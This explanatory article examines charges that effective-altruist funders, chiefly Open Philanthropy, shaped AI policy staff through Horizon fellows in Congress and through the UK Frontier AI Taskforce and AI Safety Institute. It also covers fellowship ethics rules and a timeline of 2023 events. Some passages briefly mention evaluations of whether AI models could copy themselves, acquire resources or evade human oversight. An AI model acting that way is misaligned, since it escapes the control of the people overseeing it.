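# Charges of Effective-Altruist Influence over AI Policy Staff in Washington and London

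## Effective altruism, its funders and how outside money pays for government staff

In 2023, journalists in Washington and London reported that donors and advisers with ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement, had placed or paid for AI policy staff in Congress, federal agencies and the British government. According to these reports, the staff steered officials toward fears of an AI catastrophe and away from the harms AI systems already cause, to the benefit of the leading AI companies.

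### Effective altruism and Open Philanthropy

Effective altruists try to work out, using evidence and reasoning, how a given sum of money or a given career can do the most good. The Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord founded the movement. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) describes how some of its members came to rank preventing existential risks, such as pandemics, nuclear war or rogue AI, above short-term causes, a view called longtermism. Strictly speaking, an existential risk threatens human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Much of the argument in Washington has concerned the wider class of catastrophic risks, in which AI does harm on a very large scale, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon, without necessarily causing human extinction.

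The case for extending charity to AI relies on expected value, which is the size of a benefit multiplied by its probability. Suppose a donor thinks a research programme has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing a disaster that would kill eight billion people. On average it saves 8,000 lives, and far more if the donor also counts people not yet born, so a cheap programme of this kind can have a higher expected value than a good hospital. The weak point is the probability, which nobody can measure the way a health charity counts malaria deaths. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who co-wrote the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, made roughly this objection to Politico for its October 2023 report, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. He wanted to know how likely the predicted disasters were, and how certain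 anyone was about them.

Open Philanthropy is the funder at the centre of the American charges. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and then the software company Asana, and his wife Cari Tuna. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, after the main events in dispute. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017) explains why its staff gave AI such weight. They expected AI to be good for society on the whole but saw danger in both deliberate misuse and unintended consequences. They were willing to spend heavily for a small chance of a very large effect, and thought the cause would matter most if transformative AI arrived within twenty years.

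Some of the grants went to groups that worked directly on the dangers of advanced AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to keep such systems under control, got $3.75 million over three years, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support* (2017). The Center for AI Safety got $5.2 million in late 2022, some months before it organised a public letter on the "risk of extinction from AI". Far larger sums went to institutions that brief officials. Politico counted $55 million for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology before its launch in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021, plus more than $15 million in the spring of 2023 for the RAND Corporation, a think tank with long ties to the government. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, replied that many of its AI-policy grantees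 did not particularly share its worries about catastrophe. That may well be true, but it doesn't settle how much of the advice Washington received on AI was paid for by a single funder.

### The ties to OpenAI and Anthropic

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy announced a grant of $30 million to OpenAI, paid as $10 million a year for three years. OpenAI was then a nonprofit research group, and the grant carried no shares. Open Philanthropy wanted a say in how OpenAI ran itself. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other director took on oversight of safety and governance work. He planned to visit about once a week. Open Philanthropy wrote that the case for the grant depended more on this partnership than on how OpenAI would use the money.

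The same announcement disclosed personal connections that critics later used as evidence against the funder. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. OpenAI also had business links to Moskovitz. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's company Asana in 2016, and by 2023 Asana and OpenAI shared a board member, Adam D'Angelo.

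It is hard to say how much the grant helped OpenAI. In *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a discussion on an effective altruism forum, a participant who had discussed the matter with Karnofsky saw effectively no chance that OpenAI would have failed to start without the money, and guessed that it would only have looked for investors sooner. The thread also includes the suggestion that OpenAI might have run short of money before it could persuade Microsoft to invest $1 billion. Both are guesses, and the more reassuring one relies on Karnofsky, who made the grant.

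The links to Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, were closer. Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in the company that year, though Politico did not report his share. As of October 2023, Luke Muehlhauser, Open Philanthropy's senior program officer for AI governance and policy, held one of the four seats on Anthropic's board. By then, Karnofsky had married Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, whose brother Dario ran the company.

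Open Philanthropy did not dispute these facts but objected to the motive that critics inferred from them. Levine told Politico that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic, that the OpenAI grant had been for safety work, and that it was "misguided" to think money motivated the funders or their grantees. Moskovitz pledged that any return on his Anthropic investment would go back into philanthropy. In 2025 he reportedly transferred the stake to charity, which would partly fulfil the pledge, though in 2023 outsiders had only the pledge to go on. The transfer ends the private profit, but some interest remains because a charity with Anthropic shares has more to give away when Anthropic does well.

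These ties differ in kind. The OpenAI grant gave a charity influence over a company but no claim on its profits. Moskovitz's shares gave him a direct financial interest, whatever he meant to do with the proceeds. Karnofsky's marriage is the kind of tie that conflict-of-interest law treats most strictly, since federal officials may not act on matters in which their immediate family has a financial interest, but Karnofsky was not a federal official. The people critics worried about were several steps away from him, on other organisations' payrolls, and the law treats them differently.

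### How an outside body can pay a government worker

Politico said that the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits cover the salaries of fellows on Capitol Hill as well as in the federal government. Fellows here are people who work in a public office for a limited time while an outside body pays all or part of their salary. The claim is right for federal agencies, but the text of the law does not support it for congressional offices or committees.

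The Act covers assignments to and from a "Federal agency", which the U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees* defines with a list. The list includes executive agencies, military departments, the courts and several bodies that serve Congress, such as the Library of Congress, the Congressional Budget Office and the Office of the Architect of the Capitol. It does not include any House or Senate office or committee. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's central personnel office, may add "similar agencies" of the legislative branch, so an extension to congressional offices is conceivable. But the regulations in force in June 2026, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Temporary Assignments under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)*, repeat the list without additions.

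OPM's *Intergovernment Personnel Act* sets out a fairly simple procedure for executive agencies. The agency first certifies that one of the nonprofit's main functions is to offer research, advice, education or similar services to governments or universities. The worker must already have spent at least 90 days in a career position with the nonprofit. The agency, the nonprofit and the worker then sign an agreement for up to two years, which they can extend by two more. The agency may bear all, some or none of the cost, so an assignment that costs it nothing is lawful, though a little at odds with OPM's advice that whoever benefits most should pay the larger share.

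Federal conflict-of-interest law bars people who arrive this way from taking part in a matter in which they, their close family or the organisation they are connected with has a financial interest. The director of the Office of Government Ethics reminded agencies in *Intergovernmental Personnel Act Summary* (Cusick, 2006) that the executive branch's standards of conduct apply in full to workers on detail. Central oversight is weaker, as GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that OPM lacked complete and accurate data on how agencies use the programme.

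Congress has its own rules, and both chambers ban private donations toward official expenses by default. Senate Rule 38 prohibits such donations, whether in cash or in kind. The Senate Ethics Committee's *Prohibition of Unofficial Office Accounts* allows fellowships only if they mainly serve the fellow's education, and the senator who takes the fellow on decides whether they do. The committee's *Guide for Administrators* (2021) expressly includes people on foundation fellowships. Under Rule 41, in the *United States Senate Manual*, anyone on outside pay who works full time for more than 90 days in a year must agree in writing to the Senate's code of conduct. If the service lasts more than four weeks, the supervisor must also report who pays the fellow and how much, at the start, every quarter and at the end.

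The House makes a similar exception to a similar ban. Under the House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022), a programme must not "give undue advantage to special interest groups", and offices should give fellows no duties that bring the sponsor any direct or indirect benefit. In one of the manual's examples, a pharmaceutical company may pay a scientist's full salary for a year on the Science Committee, provided she does not work on legislation that will directly benefit the company. The example is looser than the rule, which also covers indirect benefits.

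Politico's mistake therefore does not make the congressional fellows unlawful, but it does point readers to the wrong safeguards. The relevant test in Congress is whether a fellow worked on something in which the funder had an interest. The Senate committee gives two versions of this test, one for cases where a single company, individual or industry provides most of the money, and another for any "outside entity" that funds a fellowship. Neither makes clear whether an "interest" means only a financial stake or also a policy goal. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, argued in Politico that fellows should stay off any issue where their funder has specific policy interests. By that standard many ordinary fellowships would involve conflicts, since scientific societies usually sponsor fellows because they care about the science. If only financial stakes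 count, Open Philanthropy's fear of AI catastrophe is not a conflict, and the remaining question is whether Moskovitz's shares in Anthropic create one.

Enforcement was loose long before anyone complained about effective altruism. POGO's *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows* examined Senate filings up to July 2018. Of 442 reports filed since April 2016, about 14 percent did not name the source of the fellow's income and about 14 percent left out the amount. The American Association for the Advancement of Science listed 230 Senate placements over a decade, and only 30 percent of those fellows had filed both required forms. One fellow who received $60,000 from the American Nuclear Society worked on a 2016 energy bill whose nuclear provisions the society favoured. POGO thought this was an apparent breach of the rules, though it could not tell which sections he had handled.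 The House required no reports. The Senate did not ask who funded a sponsor, so fellows from one institute correctly named the institute as their source of income, although Coca-Cola and Wells Fargo helped to fund its programme.

Because of that gap, a Senate form could have met the requirement by naming the Horizon Institute for Public Service, the nonprofit whose fellows Politico wrote about, without mentioning Open Philanthropy. *Written Testimony before the Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress* (2021), by the founder of TechCongress, another technology fellowship, had asked the House for a public register of fellows. He wanted it mainly to help staff find expertise, but it would also have helped reporters.

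Outside pay for AI policy staff predates 2023 and did not originate with effective altruists. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) drew on earlier Politico reporting that Schmidt Futures, the philanthropy of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, had indirectly paid the salary of the chief of staff at the White House science office. Schmidt held investments in several AI companies at the time. Venkatasubramanian compared the two cases, calling Open Philanthropy's network "the same playbook". The U.S. Senate's *Congressional Fellowships and Internships* (2026) still lists Horizon among dozens of programmes, including congressional fellowships for geologists and for veterans.

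### Five questions inside one charge

An influence charge is the claim that officials favour a policy or belief because of who paid, chose or befriended their advisers. It raises at least five separate questions, and each needs its own evidence.

1. Does the tie exist? Grant records, disclosure forms and board lists usually settle this.
2. Did the tie decide who got the job, or what that person believes? A funder can pick people who already agree with it and never change a mind. To find out, one needs to know how the selection worked and what the candidates thought beforehand.
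3. Did those people change policy? The comparison is with what the senator or agency would have done without them, so earlier drafts and earlier positions count for a lot.
4. Did the change benefit the funder? This takes a definite interest and a definite direction of gain. Critics and Open Philanthropy disagreed, for instance, about whether a licensing rule, under which companies would need government permission to build the most advanced models, would protect the big AI companies or burden them.
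5. Does any of this bear on whether the argument about risk is sound?

An invented case shows how the answers to these questions can differ. A foundation pays for a chemist to spend a year in a senator's office, and its main donor owns shares in a company that makes household water filters. The tie is real and appears on the disclosure form. If the foundation also chose her because she thinks lead pipes are dangerous, the answer to the second question is yes as well. She drafts a bill to replace the pipes, but the senator introduced nearly the same bill two years before she arrived, so her effect on policy may be close to nothing. If she instead persuaded the senator to double the money for new pipes, households with new pipes would buy fewer filters and the donor would lose money. The donor would gain, however, if the bill handed out free filters while the pipes were being replaced. In every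 version, lead does the same damage to a child's brain, and researchers can measure that damage by studying children who drank the water.

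## London: the Frontier AI Taskforce and the AI Safety Institute

In September 2023, a few weeks before Politico's report on Washington, Politico Europe published *How Silicon Valley Doomers Are Shaping Rishi Sunak's AI Plans* by its reporter Laurie Clarke. "Doomers" is a mocking name for people who think advanced AI could kill most or all of humanity. Clarke argued that the British prime minister had moved within months from a relaxed, business-friendly policy to talk of extinction, and that people with ties to effective altruism had helped bring about the change.

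Funding worked differently in London, where the Frontier AI Taskforce sat inside a government department and had £100 million of public money. Outside donors mattered mainly because they had already paid for the research, or the employers, of people the taskforce brought in. The hardest question about influence here is whether these people changed policy, because policy changed in the same weeks as several other events.

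### From the white paper to the taskforce

On 29 March 2023 the UK government published a white paper for consultation, *AI regulation: a pro-innovation approach*. Ministers proposed that existing regulators should apply five principles: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and the chance to contest a decision. Regulators would at first have no new legal duty to apply them. Much of the detail concerned present harms. One worked example was a fictional recruitment firm whose software shortlists job applicants and may discriminate against some of them. The tone was permissive, and ministers accepted that a pro-innovation approach meant "tolerating a certain degree of risk".

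The document already covered catastrophic risks, but only briefly. In a box on risk assessment, officials proposed a central unit to watch for "high impact but low probability" risks. Their examples were AI-related biosecurity risks and existential risks from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

Some of the research behind the white paper also came from the circles that Clarke later wrote about. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge pointed out that the government had cited work by its researchers. One of the cited papers, on why governments should monitor AI development, was by Jess Whittlestone, a former CSER researcher, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directed a joint programme on AI at CSER and a sister centre, welcomed the central risk unit and was pleased that ministers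 were considering whether to monitor the computing power that companies use to train models. The government was therefore drawing on work by researchers who worried about catastrophe even when its policy was at its most relaxed.

The taskforce also predated the change of tone. Ministers first announced it in March 2023, in a review of foreign and security policy, and gave it a budget on 24 April. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* describes its purpose as giving Britain "sovereign" capabilities in foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT, and getting businesses and public services to use them. The money was for infrastructure and public service procurement, with the first pilots expected within six months. Ministers often mentioned safety, but mainly as something the public would need before it trusted the technology.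 Matt Clifford, a technology investor who chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public funder of ambitious research, advised them on the taskforce until they found a chair.

By 18 June the emphasis had changed, and the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* listed safety research as a key focus for the following months, in preparation for an international summit that Sunak had just announced. Hogarth, the new chair, was an investor who had co-written an annual survey of AI since 2018. He credited Sunak with a plan to "supercharge the field of AI safety". Ministers had good reason to expect him to share that aim, since two months earlier he had published an essay in the *Financial Times* that called for slowing the race to "God-like AI". His terms of appointment included selling his personal holdings in companies that built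 foundation models or safety tools for them, which addressed his financial interests but no other kind.

On 7 September ministers renamed the unit the Frontier AI Taskforce. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) described its mission as building a research team inside government that could evaluate the risks of the most capable models, so that companies would not be "marking their own homework". That description left out the procurement and the public-service pilots of April. But in a statement to the UK Parliament after the renaming, the government still described the £100 million as money to help Britain adopt the next generation of safe AI.

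The taskforce took on its new purpose in less than eight weeks, between 24 April and 18 June 2023. Crediting a network of advisers with the change requires evidence of what those advisers did before or during that time.

### The reported links, from strongest to weakest

Clarke's most substantial link was that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London think tank concerned with extreme risks, had seconded staff to the government. A secondee works among officials, reads drafts and may write some of them, which gives far more opportunity to influence policy than a grant or a conversation. Whittlestone, whose paper the white paper had cited, led CLTR's work on AI policy. But secondments are common in British government, and CLTR made its views public. Its response to the consultation, *Written evidence submitted to DSIT*, praised the white paper, particularly for recognising that foundation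 models might need different rules from AI built for one sector. To show that the secondees reversed the policy, one would need to know which texts they worked on and when, and compare those texts with earlier drafts.

CLTR also briefed No. 10, the prime minister's office, on the regulation of frontier AI. The briefing is good evidence of CLTR's access and of what it wanted to discuss. It is weaker evidence that CLTR influenced policy, because think tanks brief No. 10 all the time and Sunak's government never passed binding rules for the companies that build frontier models. The briefing may still have helped establish the idea that the most capable models are a separate category, which the government adopted in the taskforce's new name and in the scope of the summit.

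The next link concerned David Krueger, an assistant professor at Cambridge who works on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend. Clarke reported a grant to him from a donor linked to effective altruism, but there were several. Open Philanthropy recommended $250,000 over four years for his machine-learning research and gave $140,050 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative for a collaboration with him. A grant record headed *David Krueger* lists $200,000 from an effective-altruist fund in February 2021, to buy computing equipment for a group with fewer than two graphics processors per member. The three grants total about $590,000. Krueger is also among the recipients in *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems*, a list of grants from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna.

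The tie is therefore beyond dispute, and larger than a single grant suggests. But it doesn't show that the money formed his opinions, because the funders chose him for already working on alignment, and they paid for academic research. He helped the taskforce scope its research programme before the summit, after ministers had already decided that the programme would be about safety. He could therefore influence which safety experiments the taskforce ran, but he wasn't the reason it focused on safety.

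Clarke also pointed to partner organisations whose donors had links to effective altruism. The taskforce named six organisations in its first report:

- ARC Evals, which tested whether models could copy themselves and acquire resources without human help
- Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory
- the Center for AI Safety
- RAND
- the Collective Intelligence Project, which works on ways for the public to govern new technology
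- Trail of Bits, a cybersecurity firm

Open Philanthropy had given money to at least four of the Taskforce's partners: the Center for AI Safety, RAND, Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center, which ran ARC Evals. This is a high proportion, though it fell somewhat as the list grew. techUK's *First Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute* lists nine partners, including the commercial AI firms Advai and Faculty. By the end of October there were eleven, according to Hogarth's second report (2023).

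The pattern has an innocent explanation. In 2023 very few organisations knew how to test a model for dangerous abilities, and Open Philanthropy had been one of the few funders of such work. A government that wanted these tests within weeks would have chosen much the same organisations whoever advised it. But this explanation partly supports Clarke's case, since it means that one donor's earlier choices had largely determined which outside experts were available. ARC Evals had also worked with OpenAI and Anthropic on testing their models before release, which fits poorly with the taskforce's wish for a "neutral third party".

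The weakest evidence of a link to effective altruism was a speech Clifford gave at one of the movement's conferences. People accept invitations to speak for many reasons, so an invitation is poor evidence of belief. Clifford was also already advising on the taskforce in April, when its main purpose was to spread the use of AI.

Two other connections in the taskforce's report deserve more weight than the speech. The taskforce's advisory board included Paul Christiano, who was a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy when it made its grant to OpenAI. Its first researchers included people from Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety, as well as from DeepMind and Microsoft. The report also contains evidence against a takeover by one movement. Three of the board's seven members were security officials, including the director of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, and a fourth was a family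 doctor who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges. The taskforce's director, Ollie Ilott, came from Sunak's private office. The person Hogarth credited for the government's investment in frontier safety was Nitarshan Rajkumar, a doctoral student whom Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, had recruited in April.

### The critics, the denial and the article's mistakes

Clarke's critics came from different camps. Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI, and Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, are among the researchers who have long thought that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harms AI already does. The other two are harder to classify. Luke Kemp, a researcher associated with CSER, studies global catastrophes, and Andrea Miotti, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, thinks that advanced AI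 could cause human extinction. A person can take the danger seriously and still object to a small group of funders, researchers and companies having so much say over how governments respond to it.

The government denied that the movement was steering its policy, but it would probably have done so whether or not the charge was true, so the denial is weak evidence. Haydn Belfield, a CSER researcher, made a better argument, that the world had changed while the lobbying had stayed much the same. Belfield was not neutral, since he had contributed to one of the papers cited in the white paper and co-wrote a separate response to the white paper with a group called Labour for the Long Term. But his record is also the best support for his argument. If the same people were making similar arguments before and after March 2023, their arguments alone cannot explain why ministers reacted so differently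 in June.

CLTR gave a similar account in its consultation response, which mentioned heightened concern about societal-scale risks among the major developments since March. CLTR and Belfield had little reason to exaggerate the importance of lobbying and some reason to play it down.

The article contains at least two errors. It gets Holden Karnofsky's first name wrong, which doesn't affect the argument. More seriously, it claims that effective altruists want superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, pursued "at all costs". This reverses their usual position. Many of the people in the article feared that building such a system might kill everyone, and some wanted companies to stop trying. Clarke may have had in mind the longtermists who expect enormous benefits from superintelligence if its makers can control it. The claim also undermines the charge, because a movement that wanted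 superintelligence at all costs would have little reason to frighten a prime minister about it.

Spiked's *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI* (2023), published in December, put the charge more crudely: "The weirdos have captured Westminster". It used the label TESCREAL, which the philosopher Émile Torres and the researcher Timnit Gebru coined for a cluster of seven belief systems, from transhumanism to effective altruism and longtermism. A claim that seven ideologies captured Westminster is much harder to check than Clarke's account of particular people, grants and meetings, and none of the links she had found would be enough to support it.

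### What happened in the eight weeks

The release of ChatGPT, the open letters, the warnings of eminent scientists and Sunak's contact with the companies are all possible explanations besides the network's influence. The order of events helps to distinguish between them.

| Date in 2023 | Outside government | Inside government |
|---|---|---|
| 22 March | An open letter calls for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models | |
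| 29 March | | White paper; existential risk gets a brief mention |
| 24 April | | £100 million for a taskforce, mainly to build and adopt AI |
| 1 May | Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google becomes public, along with his warnings | |
| 18 May | | Sunak promises "guardrails" |
| 24 May | Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic visit Sunak | Joint statement mentions "existential threats" |
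| 30 May | The Center for AI Safety publishes the extinction statement | |
| Early June | | Sunak announces the summit |
| 18 June | | Hogarth's appointment; safety research becomes a key focus |

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 helps to explain why ministers wanted a taskforce for foundation models, but it had been available for months when they published the white paper and the April plan. The timing of the pause letter doesn't fit well either. Thousands of people signed it, including Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists in the world, yet a month later the government was still promising procurement and productivity.

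The language changed in May. On the 18th, LBC's *‘Guardrails’ will be put in place to regulate growth of AI* (2023) reported Sunak's view that regulation had to evolve along with the technology, and gave jobs and disinformation as examples of the threats. Six days later, after a G7 summit, he met the company heads. The UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) contains their joint statement, which says they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". It doesn't show whether the company heads or Sunak's own officials first raised the existential threats.

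This meeting gave the companies a more direct route to the prime minister than the one critics described. If OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic stood to gain from his interest in catastrophe, they did not need seconded researchers or grants to professors to encourage it, because their chief executives could speak to him in person. The companies also agreed to work closely with the taskforce, and by June they had promised it early or priority access to their models.

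The extinction statement followed on 30 May, with more than 350 signatories. It came too late to explain the wording of the joint statement of 24 May, but it probably did much to make a summit attractive. But on 31 May, Hayward (2023) wrote in *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI* that the government's approach was "keenly light touch". According to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023), policymakers were "in a state of panic" when Sunak announced the summit in June.

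None of these rival explanations is fully separate from the network. Open Philanthropy had funded the Center for AI Safety, which organised the statement, and Anthropic's president was Karnofsky's wife. Belfield's claim needs a correction because the lobbying had changed in one respect. A well-funded group had found a short sentence that hundreds of famous people would sign. But the sentence carried weight because of who signed it. Hinton and Bengio had won the field's highest prize for work they did decades before Open Philanthropy existed, and nobody has shown that grants contributed to their change of mind.

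Officials at the Government Office for Science (GO-Science) were also preparing their own paper on frontier risks, for which they consulted more than 50 experts between April and September. The work began before Hogarth's appointment, and GO-Science staff answered to the government's chief scientific adviser.

Given these dates, the public alarm of May and the companies' direct approach explain the timing better than the network does. The taskforce's partners and Krueger's role became public only in September, after the change. The CLTR secondments remain the most likely source of any earlier influence. The network did have an effect in the autumn, when the prime minister had decided to lead on AI safety and quickly needed researchers, tests and a vocabulary that a small community already had.

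### The summit at Bletchley Park

The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Its official objectives included steps that individual organisations should take to make frontier AI safer, joint research on evaluating what models can do, and a display of AI's benefits around the world. By limiting the agenda to frontier AI, the government left out most of the systems that critics worried about, such as hiring software, facial recognition and the algorithms that decide on welfare claims. These are usually narrow tools that can do harm without being near the frontier.

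Matthew Gill of the Institute for Government, a London think tank, noted in the week before the summit that it had drawn criticism for its narrow guest list and doom-laden focus. In *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit is a bold gamble*, he still thought the prime minister deserved credit for trying to lead in an area that mattered to Britain. The government had held that ambition since the spring. In April ministers wanted to make the country a "science and technology superpower", and in June they quoted President Biden's view that Britain was well placed to lead on safety. A summit on safety offered a middle-sized country a better chance of leading than an attempt to outspend American companies on models.

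In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) spoke of the chance to "seize the opportunities" of AI while giving people peace of mind that governments would keep them safe. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, agreed to the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of AI. The declaration covered fairness, bias and privacy as well as catastrophic harm, though the summit's discussions concentrated on frontier models.

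The complaint that present harms lost attention is therefore sound as a description of the summit, but less convincing for British policy as a whole. The white paper's principles stayed in place for regulators to apply. Britain also helped to negotiate the first treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and drew on the expertise of the Alan Turing Institute, according to Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025). Neither the government nor its critics published figures on how many ministers' hours and officials' posts went to each subject, so it is not possible to say how much other work the focus on frontier risk displaced.

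### The institute's staff, remit and change of name

Sunak turned the taskforce into a permanent body, the AI Safety Institute (UK AISI), in November 2023, and Hogarth stayed on as chair. The government said it would keep annual funding at the level planned for 2024–25 until 2030, as long as the institute could show that it still needed the money. In its third progress report, the institute said it had started to test advanced models for harmful capabilities before their release.

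Hogarth wrote in his first report that the department employed one researcher with experience of frontier AI when he arrived in June. The team had 50 years of such experience between them by September, and 150 by the end of October. Many of the senior people came from AI companies and universities. Geoffrey Irving, who became chief scientist, had worked at Google DeepMind. Jade Leung, later the chief technology officer, came from OpenAI and had earlier worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a group founded in Oxford that Senator Ted Cruz later complained about. Yarin Gal, the taskforce's research director, and Christopher Summerfield, a neuroscientist who led work on the effects of AI on society, both kept their posts at Oxford.

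The staff came mainly from the leading companies and the small field of AI safety research, which overlapped. This supports the critics' view that the institute recruited from a narrow world, but it doesn't show whether the reason was effective altruism or simply that few people outside that world had examined frontier models closely in 2023. Hogarth had called such researchers some of the hardest people in the world to hire, and they could have earned far more elsewhere.

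The institute's published remit was to test advanced models, conduct safety research, and exchange information with other governments, companies and researchers. In early 2024 it set out four areas for testing: misuse (for example, in chemical, biological or cyber attacks), societal impacts, autonomous systems that might escape control, and the safeguards that companies build into their models. The list does not show how staff or money were divided among the four. The taskforce had begun work on societal impacts in 2023, when the founders of the Collective Intelligence Project joined on secondment to develop social evaluations. In May 2024 the institute announced £8.5 million in grants for what it called systemic safety, which included society's defences against deepfakes and misinformation.

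The AI Safety Institute's international work focused more on catastrophic risks. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, governments agreed to work on thresholds for severe risk, and the institute noted that their text mentioned models that could help with chemical and biological weapons or evade human oversight. Sixteen companies promised at the summit to identify and manage the risks of their models. The institute also ran the secretariat for an international scientific report chaired by Bengio, with representatives from 30 countries, the EU and the UN. It compared the report to the UN climate panel's work and said that the report set out where scientists disagreed. A body that wanted only to spread alarm would have had little reason to publish those disagreements.

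Labour won the general election of July 2024. Its ministers cared more about economic growth and saw AI as a way to get it. *Code Dependency* (Shearer and Davies 2025) describes the new government's rhetoric on AI as a mix of "bullish and deferential". The government's main statement of AI policy, the AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025, promised more British AI companies able to challenge Silicon Valley. Matt Clifford, whose conference speech had been used as evidence of a doomer network, wrote this plan for using AI as widely as possible. He had also advised on the taskforce of April 2023, which had a similar focus on adoption.

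On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons and cyberattacks, and not on bias or freedom of speech. It said the institute would also set up a team with the Home Office to study the use of AI for crimes such as fraud and child abuse. Three days earlier, Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris. Hogarth, still the institute's chair, said it had focused on security from the start.

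The renaming fits the view that ministers, rather than the background of the staff, determined the agenda, since Kyle altered the remit while Hogarth and most of his senior staff remained. This is weak evidence, however, because ministers removed bias, the subject that people worried about catastrophe cared about least, and kept weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The change did almost no harm to Clarke's network and would have suited it quite well, while her critics lost one of the few parts of the institute's programme that had dealt with their concerns.

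The events of 2023 are a better test of whether advisers controlled the agenda. The taskforce got its new purpose when Sunak's priorities changed, and its hires and partners came afterwards. Ministers also did not impose binding rules on frontier companies, whatever CLTR's briefing had recommended. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* cites Clarke's article as evidence that fears of existential risk often pushed present harms aside in 2023. But the institute also describes how quickly the supposed consensus on guardrails disappeared once political power moved toward deregulation. A network of advisers that controlled the agenda should have been able to keep control for longer.

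The staff had more influence over the details. Once ministers had asked for a body to test dangerous capabilities, researchers who knew ARC Evals' work naturally asked whether a model could copy itself to another computer, while specialists in discrimination law would have asked different questions. *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the UK government's February 2024 response to the white paper consultation, described the institute's staff as "a powerful consortium of experts" working in the public interest. Ministers had chosen the field of expertise themselves, and by 2025 they had cut the part of the work closest to their critics' concerns.

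## Congress: the Horizon fellows

In Congress, outside donors paid the salaries of people who worked in lawmakers' offices, whereas in London they had funded research and the employers of people whom the government later recruited. On 13 October 2023, Brendan Bordelon of Politico reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The fellows were placed by the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had in effect created the year before. Much of the later criticism of Horizon repeats Bordelon's findings, sometimes word for word.

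### How Horizon finds and places fellows

Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder and executive director, trained as a political scientist and worked as a contractor at OpenAI for a few months. He then joined the team that launched Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), where he studied the AI workforce and helped with hiring. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy (*Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, 2023) that he had met people who understood the technology very well but had never worked in policy. Hiring them was risky, he said, and he knew of few programmes that could prepare them.

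Open Philanthropy was the main funder of CSET and already knew Zwetsloot. He had no nonprofit of his own, so Open Philanthropy agreed to run a fellowship as a trial and set aside nearly $3 million for the first group, in 2022. Zwetsloot and his colleagues worked as Open Philanthropy's consultants until they could set up Horizon as a separate organisation, which then received launch grants. Horizon spent $2.66 million in its first year of independence. By then its other supporters included the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation.

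Applicants answer written questions, sit interviews and do short paid work tests, according to the Horizon Institute for Public Service's call for 2026 fellows. Zwetsloot said in 2023 that successful applicants then take about ten weeks of part-time training, mostly online, on how Washington works and how to write for policymakers. Next, they talk to possible hosts. When a fellow and a host choose each other, Horizon pays the fellow to work there full time for one or two years. In 2023, most fellows earned $105,000 a year plus a stipend for health insurance, and recent graduates earned $70,000.

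A senator's office can turn down any candidate, and Zwetsloot said that Horizon does not direct fellows to particular offices. But Horizon decides which candidates the offices can choose from. If Open Philanthropy's views shaped the programme, they would most likely have done so when Horizon picked its fellows or trained them.

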